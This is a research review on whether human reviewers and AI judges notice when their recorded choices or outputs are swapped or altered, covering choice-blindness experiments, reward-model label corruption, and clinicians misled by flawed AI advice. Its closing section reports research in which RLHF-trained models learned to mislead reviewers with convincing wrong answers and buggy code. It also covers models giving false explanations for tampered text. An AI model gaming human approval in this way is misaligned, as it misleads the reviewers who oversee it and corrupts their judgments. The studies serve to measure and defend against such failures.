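Combining both experiments, Grassi and colleagues estimate that participants noticed 65.5% of the swaps they did not report. The estimate was 83% for photographs and 29% for faces, so the average describes neither experiment well. The estimate for faces is more relevant to the original card trick.

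People shown the card trick also had different reasons to keep quiet. Someone who has pointed at a card can't suspect that she pressed the wrong key, and to object she would have to accuse the person across the table of cheating or incompetence. A well-performed trick is also strong evidence that the card is hers, so she might sensibly decide that her memory is wrong. Grassi and colleagues accept that their results may not fully apply to such experiments, but they see no reason why covert detection should happen only at a computer.

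### Noticing a swap or working it out afterwards

According to Grassi and colleagues, people in these experiments detect the swaps but hesitate to report them. Their participants' remarks show that this happens, but how often is harder to tell, because a person can pick out a swapped pair on the sheet without having noticed the swap at the time.

A participant might identify a swap on the final sheet without having noticed it when it happened. Suppose she chooses a photograph of a stormy beach, and the computer then shows her a sunny one. She explains what is good about the sunny beach without thinking about her choice. At the end, she learns that some photographs were swapped and sees both beaches on the sheet. She remembers preferring the storm and talking about the sunshine, so she correctly concludes that this pair was swapped. The 30 people who mentioned the changes unprompted must have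 noticed at least one swap, but someone who had noticed three could have worked out the other five in this way.

Some evidence suggests that people can remember an answer well and still let an altered version pass. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) had 88 people rate, on a ten-point scale, how sympathetic 20 women looked. They then asked participants to explain some of their ratings, including three that had been shifted by three points. Participants missed about 41% of the alterations. But when told about the alterations and asked for their original ratings, they gave the altered rating on only 3% of trials. They remembered their original ratings no better where they had detected the change. Grassi and colleagues could reply that these people, too, had noticed and said nothing, and a memory test at the end cannot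 settle whether they had.

Forgetting causes the opposite error, because the test misses swaps that people silently noticed but later forgot. The face experiment allows a rough correction. Participants later picked out 53% of the swaps they had reported, 29% of those they had not reported, and 9% of unswapped pairs. If they picked out silently noticed swaps at the same rate as reported ones, and swaps they had missed at the same rate as unswapped pairs, they must have noticed nearly half of the swaps they did not report. This is only an illustration, since it assumes that nobody worked out a swap from memory at the end.

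The pupil recordings should help show whether participants noticed the swaps as they happened, because the researchers made them before participants spoke. Among the 35 people with usable recordings in the photograph experiment, pupils widened more on swap trials than on ordinary ones, by 0.65 standard deviations for swaps they reported and 0.53 for swaps they only picked out later. If participants had noticed nothing and worked out the swaps from the sheet, their pupils should not have widened more on swap trials, unless pupils also respond to a mismatch that a person isn't aware of.

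To exclude that possibility, researchers would have to show that pupils stay the same size on swaps that people truly miss. The swaps most likely to have been missed are those that participants neither reported nor picked out later, but the photograph experiment had only 16 such trials with usable pupil data, from 11 people. On those trials, pupils widened by an estimated 0.25 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.61). That interval is consistent with no widening and with as much widening as on the swaps people picked out later.

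The face experiment had more swaps of this kind, and on those swaps participants' pupils widened by 0.53 standard deviations, as much as on the swaps they reported. Grassi and colleagues had predicted no widening on such trials. Participants may have noticed these swaps too and then forgotten them, which is plausible given how many reported swaps they forgot. But the result would be equally expected if pupils widen without awareness. In that case, pupil size can't distinguish people who noticed a swap without saying so from people who didn't notice it.

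Researchers have disagreed about whether people in an earlier eye-tracking study by Pärnamets and colleagues noticed swaps without saying so. Vogel (2024), in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, cites the study as clear evidence against such covert detection, because pupils responded much more to detected swaps than to undetected ones. Grassi and colleagues point out that pupils still widened somewhat on the undetected swaps. They suspect that people missed some of these swaps and noticed others without saying so, which would produce an intermediate response.

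Even if pupil size did reliably indicate surprise, developers could hardly use it to check single judgments. When Grassi and colleagues used it to tell swap trials from ordinary ones in the photograph experiment, they were right 65.5% of the time. Always guessing the more common kind of trial would have been right about 51% of the time.

### Telling people to look for swaps

Researchers can remove most of the reasons for silence by telling participants about the swaps in advance. In 2005 Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most people would catch the swaps immediately if they knew to look for them. Vogel tested this on 200 people online, who chose between faces and then clicked the facial feature that had mattered most to them. On eight trials they saw the face they had rejected, and could click a button marked "I actually preferred the other face". Vogel told half of them about the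 swaps beforehand and asked them to catch as many as they could.

Participants who knew nothing about the swaps missed 58% of them, and those who were looking for them still missed 24%. Most of the second group's misses must be real, since participants who had agreed to catch swaps and had a button for reporting them gained nothing by staying quiet. A few may have noticed a swap but not reported it because they had come to prefer the new face. Olson, Artenie and colleagues, in *Exploring the mechanism of choice blindness*, likewise conclude that the effect does not require deception.

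The difference between 58% and 24% probably overstates how many swaps the uninformed group noticed silently. People who expect swaps will try harder to remember their choices, so they should catch some that they would otherwise have missed altogether. The uninformed group was therefore probably unaware of more than 24% of the swaps.

Participants in both groups who missed a swap were also more likely to pick the face that Vogel had falsely presented as their choice when they saw the same pair again. Someone who had secretly recognised the swap would have little reason to pick that face.

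A vague warning seems to be much less effective than telling people to look for swaps. For *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2018) showed 119 students four films of minor crimes and asked them to identify each culprit from a set of photographs. Two days later, the students explained their decisions to an imaginary judge, but for two of the four culprits they were shown a different decision from the one they had made. Before this session, some students read a warning that procedural errors can occur in eyewitness identification. Others received a similar warning or a longer explanation only afterwards, and a control group received neither.

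The students reported 18.9% of the 238 swaps at once. They reported another 5.5% when asked whether anything had seemed strange, and 36.6% after reading that the researchers had swapped some people's choices. That last figure probably includes many lucky guesses, because the researchers had swapped two of each student's four decisions.

None of the warnings significantly raised the total detection rate above the control group's. Sagana and colleagues conclude that an early warning helps people detect swaps sooner but not more often. They estimate from a statistical model that students with an early warning reported about 31% of swaps at once, compared with 19% in the control group and 14% in the two groups that had not yet been warned. The gain in speed is uncertain, though, because the 31% was significantly higher than the 14% but not the 19%.

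Sagana and colleagues also take the failure of the warnings as a sign that choice blindness does not come from inattention or social pressure, but the warning was too general to support that conclusion. Many students may instead have forgotten the face after two days, which would fit with the finding that they were more likely to detect a swap if their original identification had been correct.

The students' confidence suggests that more of them had doubts than said so. Their average confidence fell from 69% to 44% after a swap, but only from 71% to 66% when the outcome was genuine. Even if everyone who objected at once had dropped from 69% to zero, this would account for only about 13 of the 25 points, so some of those who said nothing must also have become less sure. A face that looks less familiar than expected would be enough to make a witness doubt her decision, even if she didn't suspect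 a swap.

### Trusting the person in charge

People may also keep quiet because they assume the experimenter doesn't make mistakes. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 77 students, who chose between faces on a computer and clicked on a reason for each choice. One of the buttons read "I chose the other card". The computer swapped three of the 15 choices, and between the first and second swap it displayed a fake Windows error message. An actor posing as a researcher then came to help. He acted confident with some students and told others that he lacked the skills for this kind of problem. A control group had no interruption.

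Before the interruption, between 11% and 15% of each of the three groups reported the first swap. The second swap was reported by 44% of the students who had watched the incompetent researcher, compared with 11% of those who had watched the competent one and 13% of the control group. By the third swap, the groups no longer differed significantly.

In another experiment, with 41 students, the actor posed as a fellow participant in the waiting room and either praised or criticized the laboratory. Of the students who heard criticism, 25% reported the first swap, while none of the others did. Marchant and colleagues then tried a subtler version online, in which 442 people read a welcome message suggesting that the research team was either experienced or inexperienced. As before, those with low expectations reported the first swap more often, and the difference faded on later swaps.

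Participants might have reported more swaps because they noticed more, or because they needed less evidence to report one. False alarms can help to decide between these explanations, and the answer seems to differ between the two experiments. In the waiting-room experiment, students who had heard the laboratory disparaged reported 20% of all swaps and raised false alarms on 2.9% of ordinary trials. The others reported 8% and raised false alarms on 0.4%. Sensitivity (d′) was therefore similar in the two groups, at about 1.1 and 1.2, so the disparaging remarks seem only to have made students more willing to report a swap. After the fake error message, false alarms hardly differed between groups. On the next swap, however, d′ was about 1.9 for students who had watched the incompetent researcher and 0.8 for the control group, which suggests that the first group had started to pay closer attention.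 Both comparisons are imprecise, because the waiting-room figures rest on about eight false alarms and the error-message figures on a single swap per person.

The control group in the error-message experiment behaved much like the students who had watched a competent researcher, so Marchant and colleagues infer that people trust the experimenter by default. Trust may also build up during a session. In *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks*, Vogel, Johansson and colleagues (2022) found that the later the first swap came, the less likely participants in the uninformed group were to detect it. They propose that people accept a wrong outcome when their belief that the feedback is reliable outweighs the signs of a mismatch.

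An annotator has even more reason to trust a labelling platform that has displayed her choices correctly for months. If it then shows her the wrong response, she will probably assume she misclicked, as most of the partly silent participants did in the photograph experiment. The developer then won't learn of the fault. This extrapolates from sessions of a few dozen trials with pictures, but it suggests that reviewers' silence is least informative on the platforms they trust most.

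A complaint button would not be enough, since the uninformed participants in Vogel's and Marchant's experiments had one and still left most swaps unreported. Developers would also have to tell reviewers that the record may be wrong and that checking it is part of their job. They would probably have to repeat the message, because the effect of seeing an incompetent researcher faded after a few trials.

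### What silence can show

If reviewers report 13% of swaps, as in the original card trick, 87 of every 100 wrong records will stay in the data unless someone finds them another way. A low reporting rate is therefore enough to show that complaints are a poor safeguard against corrupted labels, whether or not reviewers noticed the swaps they didn't report.

Whether people silently notice a swap matters to anyone who wants to know if reviewers invent reasons. A participant who knows that the photograph is wrong, assumes this is part of the task and says what is good about it is not confabulating, because she doesn't believe she is explaining her own choice. At least some of the silent participants in the photograph experiment did this, so researchers who count every justification of a swapped choice as a confabulation will count too many. Vogel's results make it unlikely that everyone who justified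 a swapped choice had noticed the swap, but nobody has established what proportion had.

The reporting rate gives a rough minimum for how many swaps people noticed, provided that false alarms are rare, but it gives no maximum. Researchers can get closer to a maximum by asking everyone directly instead of waiting for volunteers. In experiments on *inattentional blindness*, the failure to see an unexpected object while attending to something else, people who said they had noticed nothing could still answer questions about the object's location or colour better than chance. According to *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, people in such experiments are generally biased towards saying that they noticed nothing.

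A developer could likewise ask annotators, on both swapped and ordinary trials, whether the response on the screen is the one they chose. The question itself would prompt some of them to compare the response with their memory, so their answers would show how well they can detect a swap when asked, not how many swaps they would have noticed on their own.

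## The swap experiment with AI responses

Faces and photographs are poor substitutes for AI responses, which take longer to read and contain words and arguments that the reader can remember. *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu's preprint of March 2026, swaps participants' choices in a task much closer to an annotator's. It also tests whether AI judges accept false claims about their own choices, and how wrong labels affect a reward model. Participants failed to report 91% of swaps, which is Wu's main result and which Wu presents as a problem for training on human preferences in general. But unreported swaps are very weak evidence of how many preference labels are wrong.

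### What the participants did and wrote

Wu recruited 50 fluent English speakers through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant read 20 short conversations between a person and an AI assistant, each with two possible replies shown side by side, and picked the better reply. The conversations came from HH-RLHF, a public collection of preference data from Anthropic. Each reply was 50 to 500 characters long, about a paragraph at most.

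After half of the choices, the website paused for 0.8 seconds and then showed a single reply under the words "You selected this response as the better one". The participant had to write why she had preferred it. The reply was the one she had picked on six of these ten screens and the one she had rejected on the other four. The screen did not show whether it had been reply A or reply B. The website blocked copying and pasting and checked that each justification was in English, long enough and not too repetitive.

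Two language models then classified the 200 justifications from swap trials. A justification counted as a detection only if the participant explicitly said this was not the reply she had selected, as in "I believe you might have the responses mixed up". Eighteen justifications, or 9%, met this criterion. Wu also gave participants a questionnaire at the end, but the 9% covers only detections made during the trials.

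The models had to mark all the other justifications as "confabulated", even those that criticised the reply on the screen. That label is strange when a participant calls her supposed favourite unhelpful, since she may well be objecting to the swap. In a more informative second round of coding, four language models compared each justification with both replies to work out which reply the participant was describing, and Wu checked their answers by hand.

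| What the justification contained | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that this was the wrong reply | 18 | 9.0% |
| Details of the reply the participant had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details of the reply on the screen | 42 | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific to either reply | 71 | 35.5% |

One participant praised a reply for giving more detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which was true of the reply she had chosen but not of the one in front of her. Another praised a clear list of steps that only the swapped-in reply contained, so she had plainly accepted the swap, and the list can't have been the reason for her original choice. Cases like hers make up 21% of the total. There may be more among the vague justifications, such as "Good response. I like it", but nobody can tell which reply those participants had in mind.

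The 69 participants' answers that described the original reply are harder to interpret. Some people may not have read the screen, since they had just read both replies and could write from memory. Others may have noticed the wrong reply, assumed the website had made a mistake, and explained their real choice anyway. In both cases they gave a reason for choosing the reply they had actually picked, so it could be correct.

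Grassi and colleagues counted explanations of this kind as reports of a swap. By their rule, Wu's participants would have reported 87 of 200 swaps, or 43.5%, not far below the 56.4% in the photograph experiment. That figure is too high if many participants never looked at the screen. But Wu's rate is 9% or 43.5% depending on how one classifies the same answers, so comparing the 9% directly with the photograph result would be a mistake.

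Wu's use of language models to code the justifications adds some uncertainty. The two models that looked for explicit detections agreed on every justification, which is reassuring for such a simple task, although models can share biases. Deciding which reply someone was describing is harder. When three other models reviewed the justifications that seemed to describe the swapped reply, they reclassified 13. If all 13 left that category, it had originally held 55, so the review changed almost a quarter of the earlier classifications. Wu describes no such review for the other categories, and accepts that human coders should check at least a sample.

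### Two hundred trials from fifty people

Wu gives a 95% confidence interval of 86.2% to 94.2% for the share of missed swaps. A standard formula produces exactly this interval for 182 misses in 200 independent trials. But each participant contributed four trials, and someone who reads the screen carefully once will probably do so again. If everyone caught either all four swaps or none, each person's later trials would add no information, and the experiment would contain 50 independent observations instead of 200.

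Wu's participants weren't as consistent as that, but the 18 detections came from just 11 of the 50 people. If every swap had had the same independent 9% chance of detection, about 34 people would have detected nothing; in fact, 39 did. The difference could be due to chance, but it is in the direction we would expect if some people were more attentive than others. Treating each person's four trials as a group widens the margin of error around the 9% from about 4 percentage points to 5 or 6, depending on how the 18 detections were divided among the 11 people.

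Seven of the 18 detections came from participants who had already caught a swap and may have been watching for the next one. The detection rate for people with no reason to be suspicious was therefore probably below 9%.

Eleven of the 50 participants (22%) detected at least one swap, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 35%. A developer looking for faults in a labelling platform may care more about this figure than the detection rate per trial, because one complaint can be enough to start an investigation. At this rate, a fault that misreported four choices to each of 50 annotators would produce about 11 complaints. But if it misreported a single choice to each of ten annotators, and each had a 9% chance of objecting, the developer would have a 39% chance of receiving no complaints.

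### Why so few participants objected

The 9% detection rate in Wu's experiment is low compared with most earlier experiments. For example, in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, McLaughlin and Somerville swapped choices between pensions in an experiment with 100 people, who detected no more than 37.2% of the swaps. But participants in the original card trick objected at the time to only 13% of the swaps, even counting vague remarks, which Wu's strict definition excludes. So Wu's participants may not have been unusually bad at noticing swaps.

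They also had reasons to keep quiet. They had no button for reporting a mistake, only a box asking for their reasons. Wu admitted only people with an approval rate of at least 95% on previous tasks, and such people may be unwilling to tell a researcher that the website is broken. Like the participants of Marchant and colleagues, they probably trusted the experimenter by default. Some of the 182 silent trials could therefore be covert detections, and Wu had no measure, such as pupil size, to reveal them.

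Some swaps may have been hard to notice because the two replies were so similar. Wu excluded nearly identical pairs, but a pair could qualify if the replies differed by little more than a tenth of their characters. A participant who had compared two polite refusals would have had little reason to remember which she picked. However, the website misreported 40% of the choices it displayed, far more than a real fault is likely to, so participants had an unusually good chance of becoming suspicious.

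Wu also collected 300 justifications for trials without a swap. The study lacks a false-alarm rate, which Wu could have estimated by using the same models to search these justifications for complaints.

Wu points out that real annotation platforms often keep both responses on the screen. An annotator who sees both, with her recorded choice highlighted, can compare them again and object if the highlighted one looks worse, even if she doesn't remember her choice. This might help a great deal when one response is clearly better, but much less when the two are close.

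Nobody seems to have repeated the human experiment yet, so the evidence on swapped AI responses rests on one preprint by a single author. A replication would be fairly cheap. Researchers could show some participants both replies and others only one, use human coders, and report false alarms.

### A missed swap is not a wrong label

Suppose Wu's website had been a real labelling platform. A participant clicks on the left-hand reply, and the server stores her click. The next screen presents the right-hand reply as her choice, and she writes a sentence praising it. Her preference label is still correct, because she made her choice before the website misreported it.

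All 182 missed swaps would have left a correct label in the database, so the 91% doesn't measure how often labels are wrong, and nothing else in the experiment does either. Wu concludes more broadly that the way developers collect preferences shapes the data in ways that people cannot detect. But a swap made after a choice can't have shaped that choice. The inconsistent ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues found are more direct evidence that labels may be unreliable.

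Missed swaps could still do damage if a software fault recorded the wrong response as an annotator's choice. A developer might try to catch such faults by showing annotators their recorded choices, but Wu's result suggests that this check would miss most of them. Even then, the software would have caused the wrong labels, and the annotators would only have failed to correct them.

A developer might also use the written justifications, either as training data or as a guide to what annotators value. A swapped screen would then produce false data even though the label was right. In Wu's experiment, at least 42 justifications praised something about a reply the participant had rejected.

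Accepting a swap might also change an annotator's later choices, as it did in the face experiments. If the platform wrongly tells her that she picked a long reply, she may come to believe that she prefers long replies, and her next labels could be sincere but still reflect the swap. Wu did not test this, and lists the stability of preferences on retesting as a question for later work.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

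To measure the effect of wrong labels, Wu swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of 160,800 training pairs from HH-RLHF. Wu then trained reward models based on two language models, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma with 2 billion, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels. Accuracy was the share of test pairs in which the chosen response received the higher score. The reward margin was the average difference between the two scores.

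In the smaller model, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were swapped, by 2.5 points at 20% and by 4.5 points at 30%. The margin shrank much faster. Wu estimates that it halved for the smaller model when 16.3% of labels were swapped, and for the larger one at 32.6%.

The two measures diverge because of how reward models learn. Suppose annotators would prefer response A to response B 90% of the time. If their labels are recorded correctly, the average penalty −log σ(r_c − r_r) is lowest when A scores log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, above B. Swapping a random share s of the labels lowers the share that favour A to 0.9(1 − s) + 0.1s, which shrinks the score gap that minimises the average penalty.

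| Labels swapped | Labels favouring A | Best gap between the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. In this idealised example, swapping 19% of the labels halves the gap between the scores, but accuracy doesn't change because A stays ahead until half the labels are wrong. Real models lose some accuracy sooner because they have to learn a weaker pattern from a limited number of examples.

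The model lost 4.5 points of accuracy when 30% of the labels were swapped, about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. When 50% are swapped, the labels contain no information about which response is better, so the model can only guess. Accuracy fell by 17.4 points at that level, so the original model was only about 17 points better than guessing.

Swapping 30% of the labels also changed which response the reward model favoured on 20.4% of test pairs. Total accuracy changed much less because the original model was wrong on about a third of the pairs, and some of the changes happened to correct its mistakes.

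Swapping labels shrank the scores and also raised the correlation between a response's score and its length, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. A smaller margin isn't necessarily harmful, because dividing every score by two leaves the best answer in first place, and a developer can rescale the scores before training another model on them. But rescaling cannot remove a preference for long answers.

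Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of several answers, then rated the picks with a separate "gold" score. Picking with the original model raised the gold score by 0.335, while picking with the model trained on 50% swapped labels raised it by almost nothing, as expected from labels no better than coin flips. The scores that this second model gave its own picks still rose as it had more answers to choose from. A developer who watched only these scores would see what looked like steady improvement, but the increase is meaningless, because the highest of several random numbers also tends to rise as more are drawn.

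*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar resistance to wrong labels. Its reward model scored 0.843 on RewardBench, a standard test, when trained on the original labels. The score fell to 0.804 when 25% of the labels were replaced with random ones, and to 0.757 when half were. A random label favours the right response about half the time, so this is roughly like swapping 12.5% and 25% of the labels.

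Developers can compare two models on the same test pairs and look at where one is right and the other wrong. This can reveal damage that overall accuracy hides. Using a statistical test based on this comparison, Wu could distinguish the corrupted model from the original in 64% of comparisons when 10% of labels were swapped, and in all of them when 20% or more were swapped. But the test requires a model trained on good labels, which a developer whose labels have an undiscovered fault may not have.

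### AI judges told they chose otherwise

Developers can use language models instead of people as judges, so Wu also tested whether AI judges would correct a false claim about their choice. Fifteen models from eight providers compared 200 pairs of responses. In the next message, Wu calmly told each model that it had made the opposite choice, for example by writing "Great, so you preferred Response B" when the model had picked A.

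The models usually corrected a false claim about their choice when their first answer, with its reasoning, was still in the conversation. They accepted 0% to 34% of the false claims, depending on the model. When Wu removed the reasoning and left only the choice, acceptance rose significantly in four models, and Wu reports an increase from near zero to over 50%. In another condition, Wu stated the model's choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. Almost all the models then switched. This is a different fault from choice blindness, because Wu had not misreported the model's choice.

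Wu argues that the models were matching text rather than monitoring themselves, and their poorer performance without the earlier reasoning fits that explanation. But the models had an advantage over the human participants, who could no longer see what they had chosen. The models were more like a reviewer who can check a log of her clicks, which is also the best way for her to catch a swap. A developer who uses AI judges therefore has good reason to keep their full answers in the conversation.

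Telling a model that an answer is its own can also influence what it does next. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran et al., 2025) found that a model tended to stick to an earlier answer labelled as its own, but this tendency disappeared when the answer was attributed to a different model. A false record of an AI judge's choice might therefore make its next verdict more likely to favour the option it had rejected.

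Many of the models in Wu's test, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, were old by 2026. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) included some newer ones. The researchers first found questions on which a model's preference was stable, such as whether it would choose indie or blockbuster games. Then they inserted text favouring the other option into the model's side of the conversation and asked the model whether it had written everything itself.

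Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on the method, and never raised a false alarm. Four of the eight models identified almost none. Models often returned to their usual preference without identifying the text as foreign, much as some of Wu's participants kept describing the reply they had actually chosen. Wang and colleagues also found that models very rarely mentioned replaced text unless asked. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that models were at best modestly better than chance at telling whether their written reasoning had been edited, and no better with their own reasoning than with another model's.

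### Words replaced in a model's own replies

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) altered a model's answer while the model was still writing it, whereas Wu's AI judges could reread an unaltered answer. Whenever a model produced the word "the", Cetoli's software replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "canoe" or "hammock", and the model continued from the altered text. Nineteen models answered 100 simple factual questions, each with 100 different replacement words. Further trials used the phrase "Mandela effect", a popular name for a false memory that many people share, as a hint. Three other language models classified the replies by majority vote.

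Depending on the model, 1% to 46% of replies included a remark on the odd word. Fewer than 0.1% of all replies mentioned that a word had been replaced, and no model's rate was above 1.3%. Between 62% and 97% of replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word, but 12% to 48% of replies still contained the correct answer. The hint raised the share of replies with a remark only from 16% to 22%.

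When models did try to explain the odd word, their explanations were typically false. One correctly answered that there are seven days in a week, added "Rowboat", and then apologised, saying it had meant to write "That's all!" instead. Another blamed a typing error by the user, and a third claimed it had been trying to be playful.

People who noticed a swap made a similar mistake when they blamed it on pressing the wrong key or filling in a form incorrectly. For a person this is a reasonable guess, because such slips are common and secret tampering is rare. The text that language models learn from presumably also contains many typing errors and few cases of someone replacing a writer's words as she writes. A false explanation may therefore show only that the model gave the most likely cause of an odd word when the real cause was very unlikely.

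The models' 1% to 46% is not directly comparable with the 9% in Wu's human experiment, so it doesn't show that some models are more observant than people. A stray "rowboat" in an answer about the days of the week is easy to spot, whereas Wu's participants saw a normal reply that happened to be the wrong one. A fairer comparison would show people the same damaged answers as their own work, and they would probably object to almost all of them.

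Cetoli also measured surprisal, which is higher when the model gives a word a lower probability. After a replacement, the average surprisal of the next few words rose in all 19 models. It rose most in gpt-oss-20B, which remarked on the odd word in only 13% of replies, and second most in Mistral-Small-24B, which did so in 3%. As with the pupil measurements, this reaction doesn't necessarily mean that the model could report the alteration. An odd word can make the next words harder to predict even for a simple program that only counts which words tend to follow one another.

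The benchmark covers only models small enough to run on a single graphics card, some of them compressed, and the largest commercial models might do better. Cetoli also didn't ask the models whether anyone had changed their replies, so the results cover only what they remarked on unprompted. But asking may not reveal a change if the altered text is the only record a model has. A developer who wants to be sure nobody has changed an AI judge's verdict should store a copy outside the conversation and compare the two, as she would with a human reviewer's label.

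## Studies of reviewers facing flawed or misleading AI outputs

A reviewer who remembers her own choices well may still miss an error in the original output. Researchers measure how often people find such errors by planting them or by using outputs they already know to be right or wrong. Wrong outputs misled specialists about 10% of the time in one trial and paid reviewers about 70% of the time in another. The trials differed in what the reviewers knew, how much time they had and how persuasive the outputs were.

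### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians and gave the other half error-free ones. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

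Assessors who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored diagnostic reasoning at 73.3% on average in the group with planted errors and 84.9% in the other. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases in the group with planted errors and 90.5% in the other. If these averages cover all six cases and both groups did equally well on the three sound ones, the group with planted errors was right on only about 62% of the flawed cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians may never have read the errors.

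The researchers measured diagnoses, not detection. A physician who ignored the advice and solved the case may not have noticed anything wrong with it. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

An earlier American trial did make that comparison. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely three possible causes were. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points. The researchers also deliberately trained biased models, such as one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older (Medical Xpress, 2023). These biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points from the 73% baseline.

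Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

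With correct suggestions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. A hospital that looked only at average results with a reliable AI system might therefore conclude that it no longer needs experienced radiologists. Accuracy with correct suggestions includes whatever help the radiologists got from them, so the drop with incorrect suggestions doesn't show how much worse they did than they would have done alone.

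### Explanations and citations

Regulatory guidance at the time of Jabbour's trial called for AI models to explain their predictions so that clinicians could catch mistakes. Jabbour and colleagues therefore gave half of their participants image-based explanations alongside the predictions. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 9.1 points with an explanation and 11.3 points without one. The estimated benefit was 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the explanations may have helped moderately or not at all.

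In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A clinician who sees a marked region on an X-ray still has to work out that the model relied on the patient's age and not on signs of disease.

Language models can cite sources, which look easier to check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each question, the physicians saw the answer from CORA, an AI assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each source it cited supported its answer, and could then change their own answers.

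After seeing CORA's answers, the physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong, raising their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, a physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Of these, physicians kept their answers in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

Trusting the sources was sensible, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most physicians found a supporting source and on 65.8% of the others. But when a source seems to support a wrong answer, a physician who checks the citations may do worse than one who ignores them.

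Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supportive sources at random, though. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more likely to say that a source supported it, in which case her trust partly produced the apparent support. Physicians were told to judge support separately from correctness, with a reminder above every rating, but people may not be able to keep the two apart. To find out, researchers could attach a supportive-looking source to half the copies of the same wrong answer.

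The physicians would probably have scored higher by copying CORA's answers. CORA was right on about 87.5% of the 192 questions for which three physicians had rated the sources. The version tested ran on Llama 4 Scout, a fairly weak model by 2026. With a better model, physicians would have even less to gain, on average, from relying on their own judgment.

### Answers trained to win approval

Developers may unintentionally make a model's wrong answers more persuasive by training it on human approval, because this rewards any answer people approve of, including convincing mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect by having people judge the outputs of small language models before and after this training.

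In the question-answering task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 reviewers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They had the passage in front of them, but at about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), it would take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write tests for it.

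Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model with two different reward models. One imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other was trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models. They rewarded the programming model for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because reviewers in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

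Training raised approval in all three cases but hardly changed how often the outputs were correct.

| | Questions, imitated verdicts | Questions, Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Reviewers' verdicts that were wrong, before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| The same, after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
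| The same, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues call the share of wrong outputs approved the false-positive rate, but for someone looking for errors these are misses.

Reviewers became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, so a greater readiness to approve everything does not fully explain why they missed more errors. If half the answers are right, the Chatbot Arena training shrank the gap between the share of right answers approved and the share of wrong answers approved from about 18 percentage points to about 4. Under that assumption, the error rate is the average of the share of wrong answers approved and the share of right answers rejected, so the gap equals 1 − 2 × the error rate.

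The reviewers tried at least as hard after the model's training as before. Those answering questions used the full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The reviewers were also more confident in some of their mistakes after the training. More wrong answers to questions received a confidence rating of 100%, while the programmers' ratings mostly rose only to 75%, perhaps because they knew that hard programs often contain bugs.

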